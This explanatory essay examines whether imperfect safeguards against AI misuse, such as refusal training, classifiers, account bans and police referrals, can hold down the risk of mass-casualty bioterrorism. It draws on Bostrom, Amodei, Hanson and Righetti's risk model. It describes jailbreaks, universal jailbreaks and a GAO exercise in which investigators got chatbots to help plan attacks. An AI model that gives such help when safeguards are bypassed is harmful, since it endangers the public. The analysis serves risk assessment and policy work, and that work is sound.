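# Whether imperfect enforcement can stop rare catastrophic misuse of AI models

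## What enforcement against AI misuse consists of

Enforcement against AI misuse covers everything that stops people from using AI models to do harm, or punishes them for trying. The companies that develop the models do much of this work. They train models to refuse dangerous requests, run software that looks for such requests, and close the accounts of customers who persist. Suppliers of laboratory materials, police forces and governments do the rest. All of these controls miss some cases of misuse.

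That would be normal in most areas of law. Police leave many thefts and burglaries unsolved, but the law against theft still works because the chance of getting caught deters many people and a single unsolved theft does limited damage. It is less clear that this reasoning applies to an attack that could kill thousands. One difference is that developers cannot wait until a severe harm has happened before they decide how to prevent it, as Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. Police can learn from the burglaries they missed, but the first missed mass-casualty attack may already be the disaster that the controls exist to prevent.

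### Basic terms

Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of an AI model to help cause mass deaths or comparable damage. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguish misuse, in which a user instructs the system to cause harm, from misalignment, in which the system knowingly acts against its developer's intent, and from simple mistakes by the system. The enforcement discussed here targets users.

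An attempt is a sustained effort by a person or small group to carry out an attack. Someone who spends months gathering materials and asking a model for help has made one attempt, however many questions they asked. A single alarming question from a curious student does not count as an attempt.

Uplift is how much using the model increases a person's chance of success. If a person would succeed one time in a thousand alone and five times in a thousand with the model, the uplift is four in a thousand. Uplift varies with the person, so OpenAI plans separately for a novice who pursues a known pathogen and an expert who pursues a new one.

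The miss rate, *m*, is the share of attempts that enforcement as a whole does not stop in time. Nobody can measure it directly, because nobody has a full count of attempts. Testers can measure the bypass rate, which is the share of harmful test requests that a model answers usefully with its safeguards on. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the tests and safeguards of the company's flagship model, reports that Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio, an outside evaluator, had marked for refusal. The bypass rate on that test was therefore about 17%.

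The actual miss rate could be higher or lower than such a bypass rate. OpenAI is less concerned about a single response that gets past one layer of safeguards, because it hypothesizes that a would-be attacker needs repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps. If that is right, the miss rate could be far below the bypass rate. But the hypothesis is about novices working with a known pathogen, and it is weaker for a skilled person who lacks only one piece of information.

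Repeated attempts, however, raise the chance of successful misuse. Suppose, for illustration, that each harmful request has an independent 5% chance of getting a useful answer. Someone who makes 50 requests then has a 92% chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). But each refused request is also evidence against the person making it, so the outcome depends heavily on whether the account stays open for all 50 requests.

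### From a request to a police report

The fullest public list of safeguards against biological misuse is the *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. The Forum marked each safeguard according to whether all of its member firms mentioned it in their published safety frameworks, only some did, or the technique was still experimental. A mention is a written commitment and doesn't show that a firm uses the safeguard. The Forum made no claim about which combination of safeguards works best. The table compares these markings with OpenAI's account of GPT-6 Astra from fourteen months later. A jailbreak, in the second row, is an input that gets a model to answer what its safeguards should block.

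| Control | Frontier Model Forum, July 2025 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Experimental | Part of the vetting for less restricted access |
| Refusal training | In all members' frameworks; training against jailbreaks experimental | In use, including training against jailbreaks |
| Input and output classifiers | Automated monitoring in all frameworks; custom-trained classifiers in some | Scan of all conversations, with extra classifiers for higher-risk uses |
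| Account monitoring | In some frameworks | In use, with automated and sometimes human review |
| Tighter limits for particular users | Experimental | Stricter refusals available for higher-risk accounts and settings |

Before customers use a model, developers can filter dangerous material out of its training data or try to remove the dangerous knowledge after training. But the Forum notes that the same knowledge of pathogens also helps a model assist with vaccines.

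Suppose a customer asks for help with one step in making a dangerous pathogen. The first control is the identity check, which banks call a know-your-customer check. For Astra, it mainly determines how much help a customer can get, rather than whether they can use the model at all. OpenAI gives vetted life-science organisations access to some higher-risk biological answers after verifying the institution and reviewing the intended use. Everyone else gets a more restricted service. Vetted customers are still monitored, and they can't get the most dangerous categories of help either. Identity checks inconvenience customers and raise privacy concerns, and a determined person can sometimes get past them by deception.

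The request then reaches the model, which should decline it because of refusal training. Developers train the model on examples of good refusals and reward it for answers that human raters prefer. This changes how the model tends to respond but doesn't remove the knowledge it contains, which is why jailbreaks are possible. Universal jailbreaks are especially serious because an attacker can reuse one for many different forbidden requests without adapting it. OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this type, and says it aims to make them slow and expensive to find.

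Classifiers are separate models that check the request and the answer. OpenAI runs a fast classifier on every conversation to decide whether it concerns biological, chemical or cyber risk. Anything it flags goes to a slower model, which works out what kind of threat the answer would pose and blocks the answer if the risk is high. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds classifiers that monitor patterns inside Astra while it writes an answer. If the patterns suggest harmful content, the system pauses the text on the customer's screen until another check clears or blocks it. The classifiers also block some help that refusal training would allow, such as troubleshooting an experiment with a respiratory virus, so they block legitimate scientists too.

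OpenAI trains Astra's refusals separately from the classifiers, so that one weakness is less likely to defeat both. This is an example of defence in depth, in which an attack must get past several controls in series. The approach works better the more independently the controls fail. Separate training is a reason to expect some independence, but it doesn't measure how much there is.

Account monitoring looks at a customer's behaviour over time, whereas the controls described so far judge a single request or conversation. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says this is needed because a message that seems harmless alone may look more worrying as part of a pattern across many conversations. Monitoring depends on knowing which messages come from the same person, but many people use a model through another company's product, and all their requests may arrive under that company's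 account. OpenAI lets such companies attach an identifier for each end user, so that it can act against one person without cutting off the whole product.

When the automated systems flag an account, trained staff may look at the conversation and the user's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, find a breach of the rules, or pass the case on for closer investigation. Staff do not review every flagged account. For biological and cyber risks, OpenAI says deeper automated review is the usual step and manual review happens "in certain cases".

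A ban is the heaviest of several penalties. OpenAI can also add monitoring, apply stricter blocking, or remove only the account's access to advanced biological or cyber capabilities. When it bans someone, it may also close their other accounts, and it says it takes steps to stop them from opening new ones. A banned person can still use other services.

Only a report to the police acts against the person rather than the account. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others, and it made more than 200 such referrals in the third quarter of 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). Imminence is an awkward test for biological weapons. Someone planning a shooting may be days away from it, while someone trying to make a pathogen could spend months on preparations with no date or target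 in mind. OpenAI does describe its criteria as flexible on target, means and timing. It words its policy differently for biological misuse, stating in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it may notify the police "in egregious cases". Both wordings leave much of the decision to the company's judgement.

### Barriers outside the model

An attacker who gets a useful answer from a model still needs biological materials and equipment to make a weapon, and several controls apply to their sale. Some companies that make DNA to order screen customers' requests. Sellers of specialised equipment can verify who is buying, and governments restrict exports of dangerous pathogens and related technology. Laboratories that hold such pathogens can also vet their staff, who may already have access to materials that are hard to buy.

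Laboratory skill is a different sort of barrier, since no one enforces it. A person may obtain instructions and materials, go undetected, and then fail because the work is hard. That attempt counts towards the miss rate even though nobody gets hurt, so not every missed attempt is a successful attack. Skill is also the barrier that a model can lower most directly, because it can explain why an experiment went wrong but cannot supply samples. OpenAI therefore withholds detailed laboratory troubleshooting from the general public. It regards physical access to laboratories and materials as a remaining barrier, though not an absolute one.

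Police and intelligence services may also discover a plot without help from an AI company, for instance through a worried relative or a supplier who becomes suspicious. They are more likely to find one if suppliers, laboratories and developers pass on what they notice. The Forum recommends secure channels for sharing this information and lists privacy law, commercial secrecy, and a lack of trust between organisations in different countries as obstacles.

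Public-health response starts after an attack has begun. Early detection of an unfamiliar pathogen gives doctors and governments more time to isolate patients and deploy treatments or vaccines. These measures reduce the deaths that follow a miss but not the miss rate itself. Reducing those deaths may matter just as much to the final risk.

Another reason the Forum gives for attention to these outer barriers is that, as models become cheaper to train, other developers may produce equally capable ones with no safeguards. One company's careful classifiers would then protect much less, but controls on materials apply whichever model the attacker uses.

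### Three meanings of "patchy"

People who call this system patchy can have quite different faults in mind, and the remedy depends on which one they mean.

One fault is a control that sometimes fails. In spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, posed as malicious users of four popular chatbots. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) reports that safeguards responded on all four, but the investigators still obtained information that could help with conventional attacks. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) points out that the GAO did not assess whether an attack would have succeeded, so the exercise is much better evidence that safeguards can be bypassed than of the miss rate. Developers can improve the control or add another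 that fails in different circumstances.

Elsewhere the control may be missing. Some DNA suppliers do not screen orders, and anyone can run an open-weight model, one whose parameters are free to download, without the developer's safeguards. The average share of attempts that providers stop is misleading when attackers can choose their provider. Nine of ten providers might each stop 99% of attempts while the tenth stops none. About 11% of attempts would get through if attackers chose a provider at random, but nearly all would if every attacker looked for the weakest one. Better classifiers at the other nine would make almost no difference to attackers who had found the tenth.

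The remaining fault is failing to act on a detection, or acting too late or too weakly. In the GAO's tests, one company suspended an investigator's account only after the testing had ended. A far graver case is the shooting at Tumbler Ridge in Canada, which involved no advanced weapon. 정 (2026), in *[AI & LAW] 오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯*, a Korean legal column, reports that in June 2025 OpenAI detected activity related to gun violence on a ChatGPT account and suspended it, but did not tell the police. Eight months later the account's user killed eight people. OpenAI says the conversations justified a suspension but fell short of its higher internal standard for a police report. A more accurate classifier would not have changed that decision, because OpenAI had already detected the activity. It is unproven that a report would have prevented the killings, and the courts have not yet ruled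 on OpenAI's liability.

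## The argument that small failure rates are unacceptable

Some argue that imperfect enforcement would be intolerable if a weapon of mass destruction became easy to make, because enough people would want to use it that some would get past any realistic system of control. The best-known version of this argument is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. The paper is about technology in general, but the same reasoning now appears in debates about AI models.

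### Easy nukes

Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Luckily, a bomb later turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom begins by asking what would have happened if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough.

Bostrom goes through the options and finds that none of them works. Szilard could have kept quiet, but other physicists would have made the same discovery. A government could have banned nuclear physics, but the ban would have made people guess at the reason, and eventually someone would have leaked the secret. Confiscating the materials would have failed because glass, metal and batteries are everywhere. Before long any inventive science student could have built a bomb, and he expects that nihilists, extortionists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would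 have destroyed many cities.

He calls this a Type-1 vulnerability, meaning a technology so destructive and so easy to use that it makes the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, given how little power states now have to stop every individual from breaking the law. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or the loss of more than half of world economic output for over a decade. Bostrom regards it as an open question whether such a technology is coming, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it isn't.

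The people who would use the weapon belong to a group Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", who would act in ways that destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He thinks every large population contains some such people, because human character varies so much that a small fraction will do almost anything. Their motives might be ideological hatred, revenge or delusion.

The threat of punishment deters many burglars, but it fails against the residual, because someone who is willing to die in the attack or doesn't care what happens afterwards has little to fear from prison. Bostrom concludes that deterrence would be inadequate against a sufficiently destructive technology even if every attacker were certain to get caught. Punishment would still deter some other attackers, such as an extortionist who hopes to survive and spend the ransom. But enforcement has to stop the residual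 before they attack.

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million is undeterrable in this way. One in a million of the world's eight billion people is about 8,000. If each of them tries once to destroy a city and enforcement stops 99.9% of the attempts, about eight cities are still destroyed. That enforcement rate is generous, since no police force stops 99.9% of any common crime. The one-in-a-million figure is much less reliable, because Bostrom gives no data for it. It is also a number of people rather than a number of attacks per year, and many people willing to destroy a city might never try.

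How good enforcement has to be also depends on how much damage one successful attack does. Bostrom describes a "moderately easy" bomb, which takes five semi-skilled people a year to build and has a yield of a few kilotons. He thinks most cities might survive in that world. If the same effort instead produced a pathogen that kills billions after a single release, he expects civilisation would fall within a few years. A Type-1 vulnerability can therefore arise when moderate harm is extremely easy to cause or when extreme harm is moderately easy to cause.

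If each of the 8,000 attackers could build a bomb that kills five million people, it would take about 240 bombs to kill 15% of humanity, the threshold for what Bostrom counts as devastation. Enforcement that stopped 97% of the attackers would hold the death toll to about that level. If each of them could release the pathogen instead, stopping 99.99% would still leave about a 55% chance that at least one got through.

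Catastrophic misuse of an AI model includes attacks that civilisation would survive, such as one that killed several thousand people. A successful attack is more likely at this lower threshold, but it is also harder to argue that society should make any sacrifice, however large, to prevent one.

### Amodei's version

Dario Amodei applies similar reasoning to AI in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). Amodei runs Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. He worries most about misuse in biology.

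Amodei points out that large-scale destruction requires both motive and ability, and suspects that the two rarely occur in the same person. Someone who could release a plague today probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose. There are rare exceptions, such as Bruce Ivins, the biodefence researcher who seems to have carried out the anthrax attacks of 2001. A "disturbed loner", as Amodei puts it, may want to kill many people but lacks the skill and discipline to do it with a pathogen.

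Amodei fears that a capable model would supply what the loner lacks by guiding him through the whole process over weeks or months, as technical support guides a customer with a faulty computer. Whereas Bostrom's weapon is dangerous because it is simple, this one would still be complicated, but the attacker would no longer have to understand it.

Amodei thinks the best objection is that people who could use a model this way may not want to. A biological attack may infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular victims, takes months of patience, and doesn't fit the military fantasies that many violent people have. He accepts that these deterrents may protect us, but calls them "very flimsy protection" because motives change and organised terrorists do have patience. Some later evidence supports his last point. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) describes University of Cambridge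 research which found that Boko Haram militants had used several AI tools, including to design explosive devices. This shows that a terrorist group will turn to AI for help with conventional weapons, but not that it would choose a pathogen.

Amodei writes that the wish to kill as many people as possible "only has to materialize once", but he doesn't conclude that companies must withhold any model whose safeguards sometimes fail. He would bet against an immediate attack once attacks become widely possible, and sees a serious risk only when he adds up millions of people over a few years. He also says that all models can be jailbroken, and proposes further defences, including classifiers, legislation and better protection against disease.

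### The premises

The strict version of the argument, which neither Bostrom nor Amodei states in quite this form, goes as follows:

1. Some people would carry out a mass-casualty attack if they could, and no threat of punishment would stop them.
2. A sufficiently capable AI model would give many of these people a realistic chance of success.
3. Every enforcement system misses some share of attempts.
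4. When there are many attempts, even a small miss rate will probably let through one that succeeds.
5. A single success would be so bad that no benefit of making the model available could justify it.
6. Therefore no miss rate above zero is acceptable.

Hardly anyone disputes the third premise. Whether the fourth holds depends on numbers that the first two leave vague. "Some people" could mean ten or ten thousand, and a "realistic chance" could be one in two or one in a thousand.

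### A formula for the risk

Suppose people make *A* attempts a year. Enforcement misses a share *m* of them, and a share *s* of the missed attempts succeed. The expected number of catastrophes a year, written λ (lambda), is then

λ = *A* × *m* × *s*

If there are 1,000 attempts a year and both *m* and *s* are 1%, enforcement misses ten attempts a year, and one in a hundred missed attempts succeeds. That gives λ = 0.1, or one catastrophe every ten years on average.

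If catastrophes happen once every ten years on average, the first can come before or after year ten. If attempts succeed or fail independently, the chance of no catastrophe in a year is e^(−λ), where e is about 2.718, so the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−λ). Over ten years, λ is ten times as large. In the table, *m* and *s* stay at 1% and only the number of attempts changes.

| Attempts a year | λ | Chance of at least one catastrophe in a year | Chance over ten years |
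|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.1% | 1.0% |

The same 1% miss rate looks intolerable in the top row and fairly minor in the bottom one. Better enforcement alone would have to cut the miss rate from 1% to 0.01% to bring the top row's risk down to the bottom row's level. So knowing that a developer's safeguards reportedly stop 99% of attempts is not enough to judge whether they are good enough.

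The physician John Sotos had already used very similar mathematics in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) to estimate how long a civilisation can last once many of its members are able to destroy it. He multiplies the number of people or groups with that ability by the yearly probability that each uses it, and finds that the median survival time is about 0.7 years divided by the product. If the product is 0.1, half of such civilisations are destroyed within about seven years. If it is 0.001, half are destroyed within about 700 years. Sotos assumes that the weapon always works, so his model has no separate term for a failed attack.

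Both calculations assume that the rates stay constant and that attempts are independent. Neither assumption is safe for AI misuse, because a universal jailbreak, for example, could weaken enforcement for many attackers at once. In an extreme case, enforcement works perfectly in 99 years out of 100 and fails completely in the other. The average miss rate is still 1%, and with 1,000 attempts a year the long-run average is still one catastrophe every ten years. But the chance of a catastrophe in a randomly chosen year falls from 9.5% to 1%, because all the catastrophes happen in the bad year, which has about ten of them. At the same average miss rate, shared weaknesses can therefore make a catastrophe less likely in any given year while making the worst year much worse.

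The number of attempts may also rise after the first success. Bostrom expects the idea of such an attack to influence people everywhere more strongly once someone has carried one out. Amodei notes that murderers copy each other's methods, and that serial killings became less common and mass shootings more common though no change in technology explains the shift.

The rates would also change as models improved. Amodei says Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that models might already double or triple a person's likelihood of success in several relevant areas. If *s* tripled in the top row of the table, the yearly risk would rise from 9.5% to 26%. If three times as many people also tried because their odds were better, it would rise to 59%. The miss rate would then have to fall to a ninth of its original value to bring the risk back to 9.5%. A miss rate that was acceptable for one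 model may therefore be too high for its successor.

### When better enforcement helps

When λ is well below one, the chance of at least one catastrophe is almost equal to λ. Better enforcement therefore reduces the risk roughly in proportion to the drop in the miss rate, without eliminating it. In the top row of the table, for instance, halving the miss rate would cut the yearly chance from 9.5% to 4.9%.

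When λ is large, the same improvement barely changes the chance of a catastrophe. If λ falls from 5 to 2.5, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year falls only from 99.3% to 91.8%. Enforcement would have to miss about 500 times fewer attempts to reduce that chance to 1%. Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario describes this situation, which is why he sees so little hope in ordinary law enforcement there and turns to near-universal surveillance.

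But the expected number of catastrophes still halves, from five a year to two and a half. If each one kills 10,000 people, the better enforcement saves 25,000 lives a year on average. The improvement is close to worthless only if the first catastrophe is so destructive that later ones don't matter, as in Sotos's model. For attacks that kill thousands, a large λ is a reason to add much stronger measures, but the existing ones are still worth improving.

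Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people in the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation with some future technology. It might take one, if a single attack could kill everyone, or thousands, if each attack killed a million people. He treats the required number as about equally likely to fall in each tenfold step of this range. Halving the residual moves it by only about 0.3 of a tenfold step, so if the range covers four steps, halving it matters in about 7.5% of cases. In the rest, either half the residual is still enough to devastate civilisation or the full residual was already too small.

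Uncertainty about λ has a similar effect. Suppose there is a 10% chance that λ is 5 and a 90% chance that it is 0.01. The overall chance of a catastrophe in a year is 10.8%, and nearly all of it comes from the first possibility. Halving the miss rate lowers the overall chance only to 9.6%. So even someone who thinks the risk is probably small should care about the unlikely case in which it is large, because modest improvements in enforcement do little to reduce the risk in that case.

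### What the argument proves

If many undeterrable people would try, and those whom enforcement misses have a good chance of success, then a miss rate that would be excellent for ordinary crime can still leave a high risk of catastrophe. But the bottom row of the table shows that the arithmetic doesn't support the sixth premise's claim about every miss rate above zero.

A defender could keep the strict conclusion by insisting that the fifth premise is absolute, so that any probability of catastrophe is too high. But that standard would also require universities to stop teaching virology, because there is some small chance that a graduate will one day use the knowledge to kill, and few people would accept that. Once a defender allows that some probabilities are low enough to tolerate, the argument needs estimates of *A*, *m* and *s*, and a view about how much risk is acceptable.

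### Hanson's objections

The economist Robin Hanson responded soon after Bostrom released the paper, in a post on his blog Overcoming Bias titled *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (Hanson, 2018). He doubted that the world is becoming more vulnerable in the way that easy nukes illustrate. People often warn that small groups can do more and more damage with guns, bombs, germs or computer hacking, but Hanson had not seen a data series that showed such a trend for any of them. He added a remark by Anders Sandberg, who had found that the theoretical lethality of weapons through history rose steeply up to the hydrogen bomb. But the heavier weapons need large support teams, and Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage done by small actors.

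Hanson also worries that "bad cases make bad law". Lawyers warn against changing the law to suit extreme cases, and he thinks the same caution applies to policy based on very unlikely disasters. Stronger government could also go badly wrong in extreme scenarios, and it may be very hard to weigh these against the disasters it is meant to prevent. Bostrom barely discusses the downsides of stronger governance in his paper, on the grounds that they are already well known. Hanson replies that anyone looking for new benefits of governance should look for new dangers as well.

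This second objection weakens the fifth premise, because the measures needed to reach a zero miss rate might themselves cause a disaster. It gives no reason to think that λ is small.

The objection about missing trends is harder to answer because it challenges the most important premises. If destructive people were common and weapons were getting easier to make, mass-casualty attacks should be getting more frequent. The usual reply is that such attacks have been rare partly because they are difficult, so their rarity is weak evidence about how common they would be once AI has removed the difficulty. In the formula, λ may be low because *A* is low or because *s* is low, and a capable model raises *s* directly.

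There is good evidence that some groups had the motive but failed for lack of ability. According to the Belfer Center's *The U.S.-Russia Joint Threat Assessment of Nuclear Terrorism*, al-Qaeda and groups from the North Caucasus tried to acquire nuclear weapons, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo systematically sought them. Aum also tried to produce anthrax and Ebola. Amodei points out that one of its members, Seiichi Endo, had trained in virology at Kyoto University but still lacked the expertise and resources to succeed. The cult instead used the nerve gas sarin, which killed 14 people on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

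Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, though. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* (2026) notes that the United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biology and biomedicine a year, yet the deadliest biological attack in its modern history is the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. For decades, a growing number of people have had much of the relevant knowledge without carrying out a deadlier attack. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University concludes in the article that having the skills doesn't necessarily mean wanting to use them.

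Amodei can accept this, because he already expects skilled people to be the least likely to attack. He is worried about everyone else, whose behaviour may differ from that of PhD biologists. He predicts that if biological attacks no longer took much skill, many unskilled people with a motive to kill would attempt them, just as such people already commit crimes that take little skill, such as school shootings. This is a reasonable guess, but a school shooter may want things from the crime that a slow and invisible disease can't provide.

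The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, gives another reason not to rely too much on the past. He argues that people usually find dangerous weapons by using a better understanding of nature to direct the search, rather than by chance. Centuries without anyone finding an easy way to cause mass destruction are therefore weak evidence about what people will find once their understanding improves. The opposite view, which he calls the Friendly World Hypothesis, is that people are extremely unlikely ever to find a capability that makes the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even under the weak governance we have now. He treats the two hypotheses as ends of a range and doesn't claim to know where the truth lies.

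Batalis counts fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in all of history, and she says that so few cases make it hard to tell whether a lack of knowledge or something else holds people back. The Stanford microbiologist David Relman says in a Financial Times article, republished by The Irish Times, that scientists have not yet reached a consensus on how much risk AI poses in biology.

An older dispute about nuclear terrorism shows how slowly experience settles such questions. In 2006 the nuclear security scholar Matthew Bunn published a model with the same basic structure as the formula above. BASIC's *The P[b(j)] of Proliferation* lists some of his inputs, including two plausible terrorist groups, each with a 30% chance per year of trying to acquire a weapon, or 0.6 attempts a year in total. His result was a 29% chance of an attack within ten years, or just over 3% a year, which implies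 that roughly one attempt in twenty ends in an attack. A 2007 post on the blog Arms Control Wonk called the calculation plausible but favoured an estimate ten times lower, given how hard it is to obtain the material for a bomb. Nobody has carried out such an attack in the twenty years since. The chance of that was about 50% on Bunn's estimate and about 93% on the blog's, so the absence of an attack favours the lower estimate, but by less than two to one.

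## Estimating how many people would try and how many could succeed

Biological attacks have a longer history than nuclear terrorism, but the best-known ones were all far smaller than the disasters that worry Bostrom and Amodei. In 1984 followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated restaurant salad bars in The Dalles, Oregon, with salmonella to keep local people from voting in a county election. About 750 people fell ill and nobody died. The attackers chose a germ that rarely kills, so the outcome is weak evidence about what someone who wanted mass deaths could do.

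Aum Shinrikyo wanted mass deaths and was rich. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates that the cult spent about $60 million on weapons of mass destruction. Its biological work failed several times, possibly because it could not keep its equipment sterile. It instead carried out a sarin attack in 1995, which killed 14 people and severely injured 50 others. David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer that the cult never worked out where and how to release the gas. Its original plan could have killed hundreds of people, perhaps thousands.

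Bruce Ivins, the main suspect in the 2001 anthrax letters, had the skill that Aum lacked. The letters killed five people and made 17 others ill. But anthrax doesn't spread from person to person, and the sender used only a few grams. As far as anyone knows, no terrorist has combined Aum's ambition with a professional's training. Righetti cites a count of nine deaths from biological terrorism between 1970 and 2019, including the five from the letters.

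### What a short record can show

One way to estimate the risk is to divide the number of attacks by the number of years. Terrorists have started zero epidemics on purpose, but that count is compatible with very different rates. If the true chance were 0.15% a year, the probability of fifty years without such an attack would be about 93%. At 1% a year, it would still be 61%. The absence of attacks would be surprising only if the chance were at least around 6% a year, which would bring the probability down to 5% or less.

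The known cases are also a skewed sample. Someone who considers using a pathogen, decides it is too difficult and buys a gun instead will be recorded as a mass shooter, if he appears in the records at all. Yet his behaviour matters a great deal if AI removes the difficulty that put him off. Police may also stop plots without publicising them. Publicly recorded incidents involving the poison ricin average about 0.3 a year in the United States, but some of the specialists Righetti interviewed felt strongly that more than ten people a year set out to use it.

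Another bias makes attackers look more competent than they are. People who compile databases of plots are more likely to hear about successes than about someone who gave up after a month, so the recorded success rate is probably too high. A long-run average also can't predict when attacks will surge, because terrorism comes in waves. Jihadist attacks in the West, for example, rose from fewer than five a year to more than fifteen in the 2010s.

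### Righetti's calculation

Righetti, a researcher at the non-profit GovAI, deals with this by splitting the problem into parts, some of which have much better evidence than the whole. He considers one scenario, in which one to five people make and release a known virus and the epidemic kills more than 10,000 people. He leaves out governments, larger groups such as Aum, and non-contagious agents such as anthrax, so his result is closer to a lower bound on the biological risk from AI than to an estimate of all of it.

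The calculation multiplies six numbers:

people with the means × laboratory success × operational success × share who try × chance of an epidemic × deaths

The first number is the easiest to estimate. Righetti estimates how many people worldwide could afford the equipment and groups them by training: about 150,000 laboratory biologists with a PhD, 20 million people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (called science graduates here), and 200 million others.

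Laboratory success is the chance that such a person could produce a virus about as complex as influenza if they had the equipment and the police did not interfere. Righetti estimates this chance at 20% for the PhDs, 1% for the graduates and 0.05% for everyone else. Some of the experts he interviewed thought that even a biologist with a PhD would struggle to make a virus outside their own specialism, while others thought most novices could do it with online courses.

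Righetti estimates that about a third of would-be attackers who put in one month of work would go on for three months, and 8% for a year. In a survey he drew on, the median respondent gave a science graduate a 0.8% chance of success after three months and 7% after a year. Most of the successes would therefore come from the few who keep going. To make a large difference, AI would have to help people who would otherwise quit after three to six months.

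Operational success is the chance that someone who could make the virus in a good laboratory would also succeed in the real world, where they must obtain materials, set up a working laboratory, avoid detection and release the virus. Righetti puts it at 65% for the PhDs and 26% for the other two groups. The summary table in his report labels these figures as the share who "would still be caught or stopped", which is the opposite. Treating them as success rates roughly reproduces his totals, while taking the label literally gives about three times as many capable people.

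The fourth number is the share of people who would try in a given year, which Righetti defines as putting in at least a month of effort. He estimated it for science graduates in several ways:

- Past cases of people who sought biological weapons, and might have chosen a contagious one if they could, suggest about 0.01 attempts per million graduates a year.
- Plots to assassinate US presidents, which he uses as a stand-in for rare and extreme violence, suggest about 0.1.
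- The number of people with relevant extreme beliefs, multiplied by the share who act on such beliefs, gives a lower bound somewhere between 0.00002 and 0.01.
- Experts and forecasters in a survey gave answers from 0.01 to 100, which he treats as an upper bound.

The lowest and highest of these figures differ by a factor of five million. Righetti settled on 0.03 attempts per million graduates a year, with a range from 0.003 to 0.3. That is roughly 2,000 times rarer than homicide in the United States. Over 35 years, it would come to about one graduate in a million if nobody tried twice, which is close to Bostrom's guess about the apocalyptic residual. Righetti set the rate for PhDs ten times higher because they are more aware of the option and more likely to expect success.

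For the last two numbers, he gives a released virus a 20% chance of causing an epidemic, since the attacker may choose a virus that doesn't spread well among people. He bases the death toll on natural pandemics, using an average of 2.5 million and a range of 100,000 to 10 million.

### What changes if AI can coach an attacker

Righetti then imagines a future AI system that passes two tests. In a randomised trial, it enables an extra 10% of science graduates to produce an influenza virus from start to finish within three months. In another, it helps graduates write attack plans that a panel of national security judges scores at 7 out of 9. Teams with only the internet scored 3.5 in a 2023 study. The table gives his central values before and after, with the product of each column in the bottom row.

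| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the means | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.05% → 1% |
| Operational success | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Attempts per million people a year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Releases a year | 0.006 → 0.012 | 0.002 → 0.034 | 0.0003 → 0.010 |

Righetti keeps the operational rates the same even though the AI is good at planning. He reasons that people who can make a virus only with AI would be less able on average than those who can make one today, and he assumes this roughly cancels out the AI's help.

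Adding up the bottom row and multiplying by the 20% chance of an epidemic gives an annual chance of an epidemic of 0.15% today and 1.1% with the AI. In Righetti's simulations, which varied the inputs, the chance rose from 0.15% (90% range: 0.02% to 1.4%) to about 1.0% (0.15% to 13%). He estimates 2,000 deaths a year today (146 to 35,000) and 14,000 with the AI (1,200 to 305,000). The 14,000 figure assumes that nobody adds new safeguards. He estimates about 50,000 deaths a year if AI also helped attackers find a more dangerous virus.

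The figures of 2,000 and 14,000 deaths a year are the medians of Righetti's simulations, although he calls them expected deaths. Expected harm is an average, which is much higher here because a few very bad outcomes pull it up. If the uncertainty follows a lognormal distribution, which fits his ranges fairly well, the averages are about four times the medians, or roughly 8,000 and 58,000 deaths a year. The averages are the right figures for comparing the risk with the cost of a safeguard.

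The same inputs fit the formula λ = *A* × *m* × *s*. Multiplying each group's size by the share who try gives *A*, which for lone attackers is about 2.6 attempts a year today and 5.2 with the AI. Both are lower than any value in the earlier table, which began at ten. Most of these attempts fail in the laboratory. About one in 1,700 ends in an epidemic today, and about one in 465 with the AI. The inputs don't give the miss rate, *m*, separately, because operational failures include bad planning as well as police work and supplier screening. Even if enforcement caused all of these failures, it would stop only about three-quarters of the amateurs who could make a virus.

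### Which numbers matter most

About three-quarters of today's risk comes from the PhDs, although the graduates outnumber them by more than a hundred to one. With the AI, the graduates account for about 60% of the risk and the PhDs for about a fifth. AI that doubled the PhDs' laboratory success and helped nobody else would raise the yearly chance from 0.15% to only about 0.27%.

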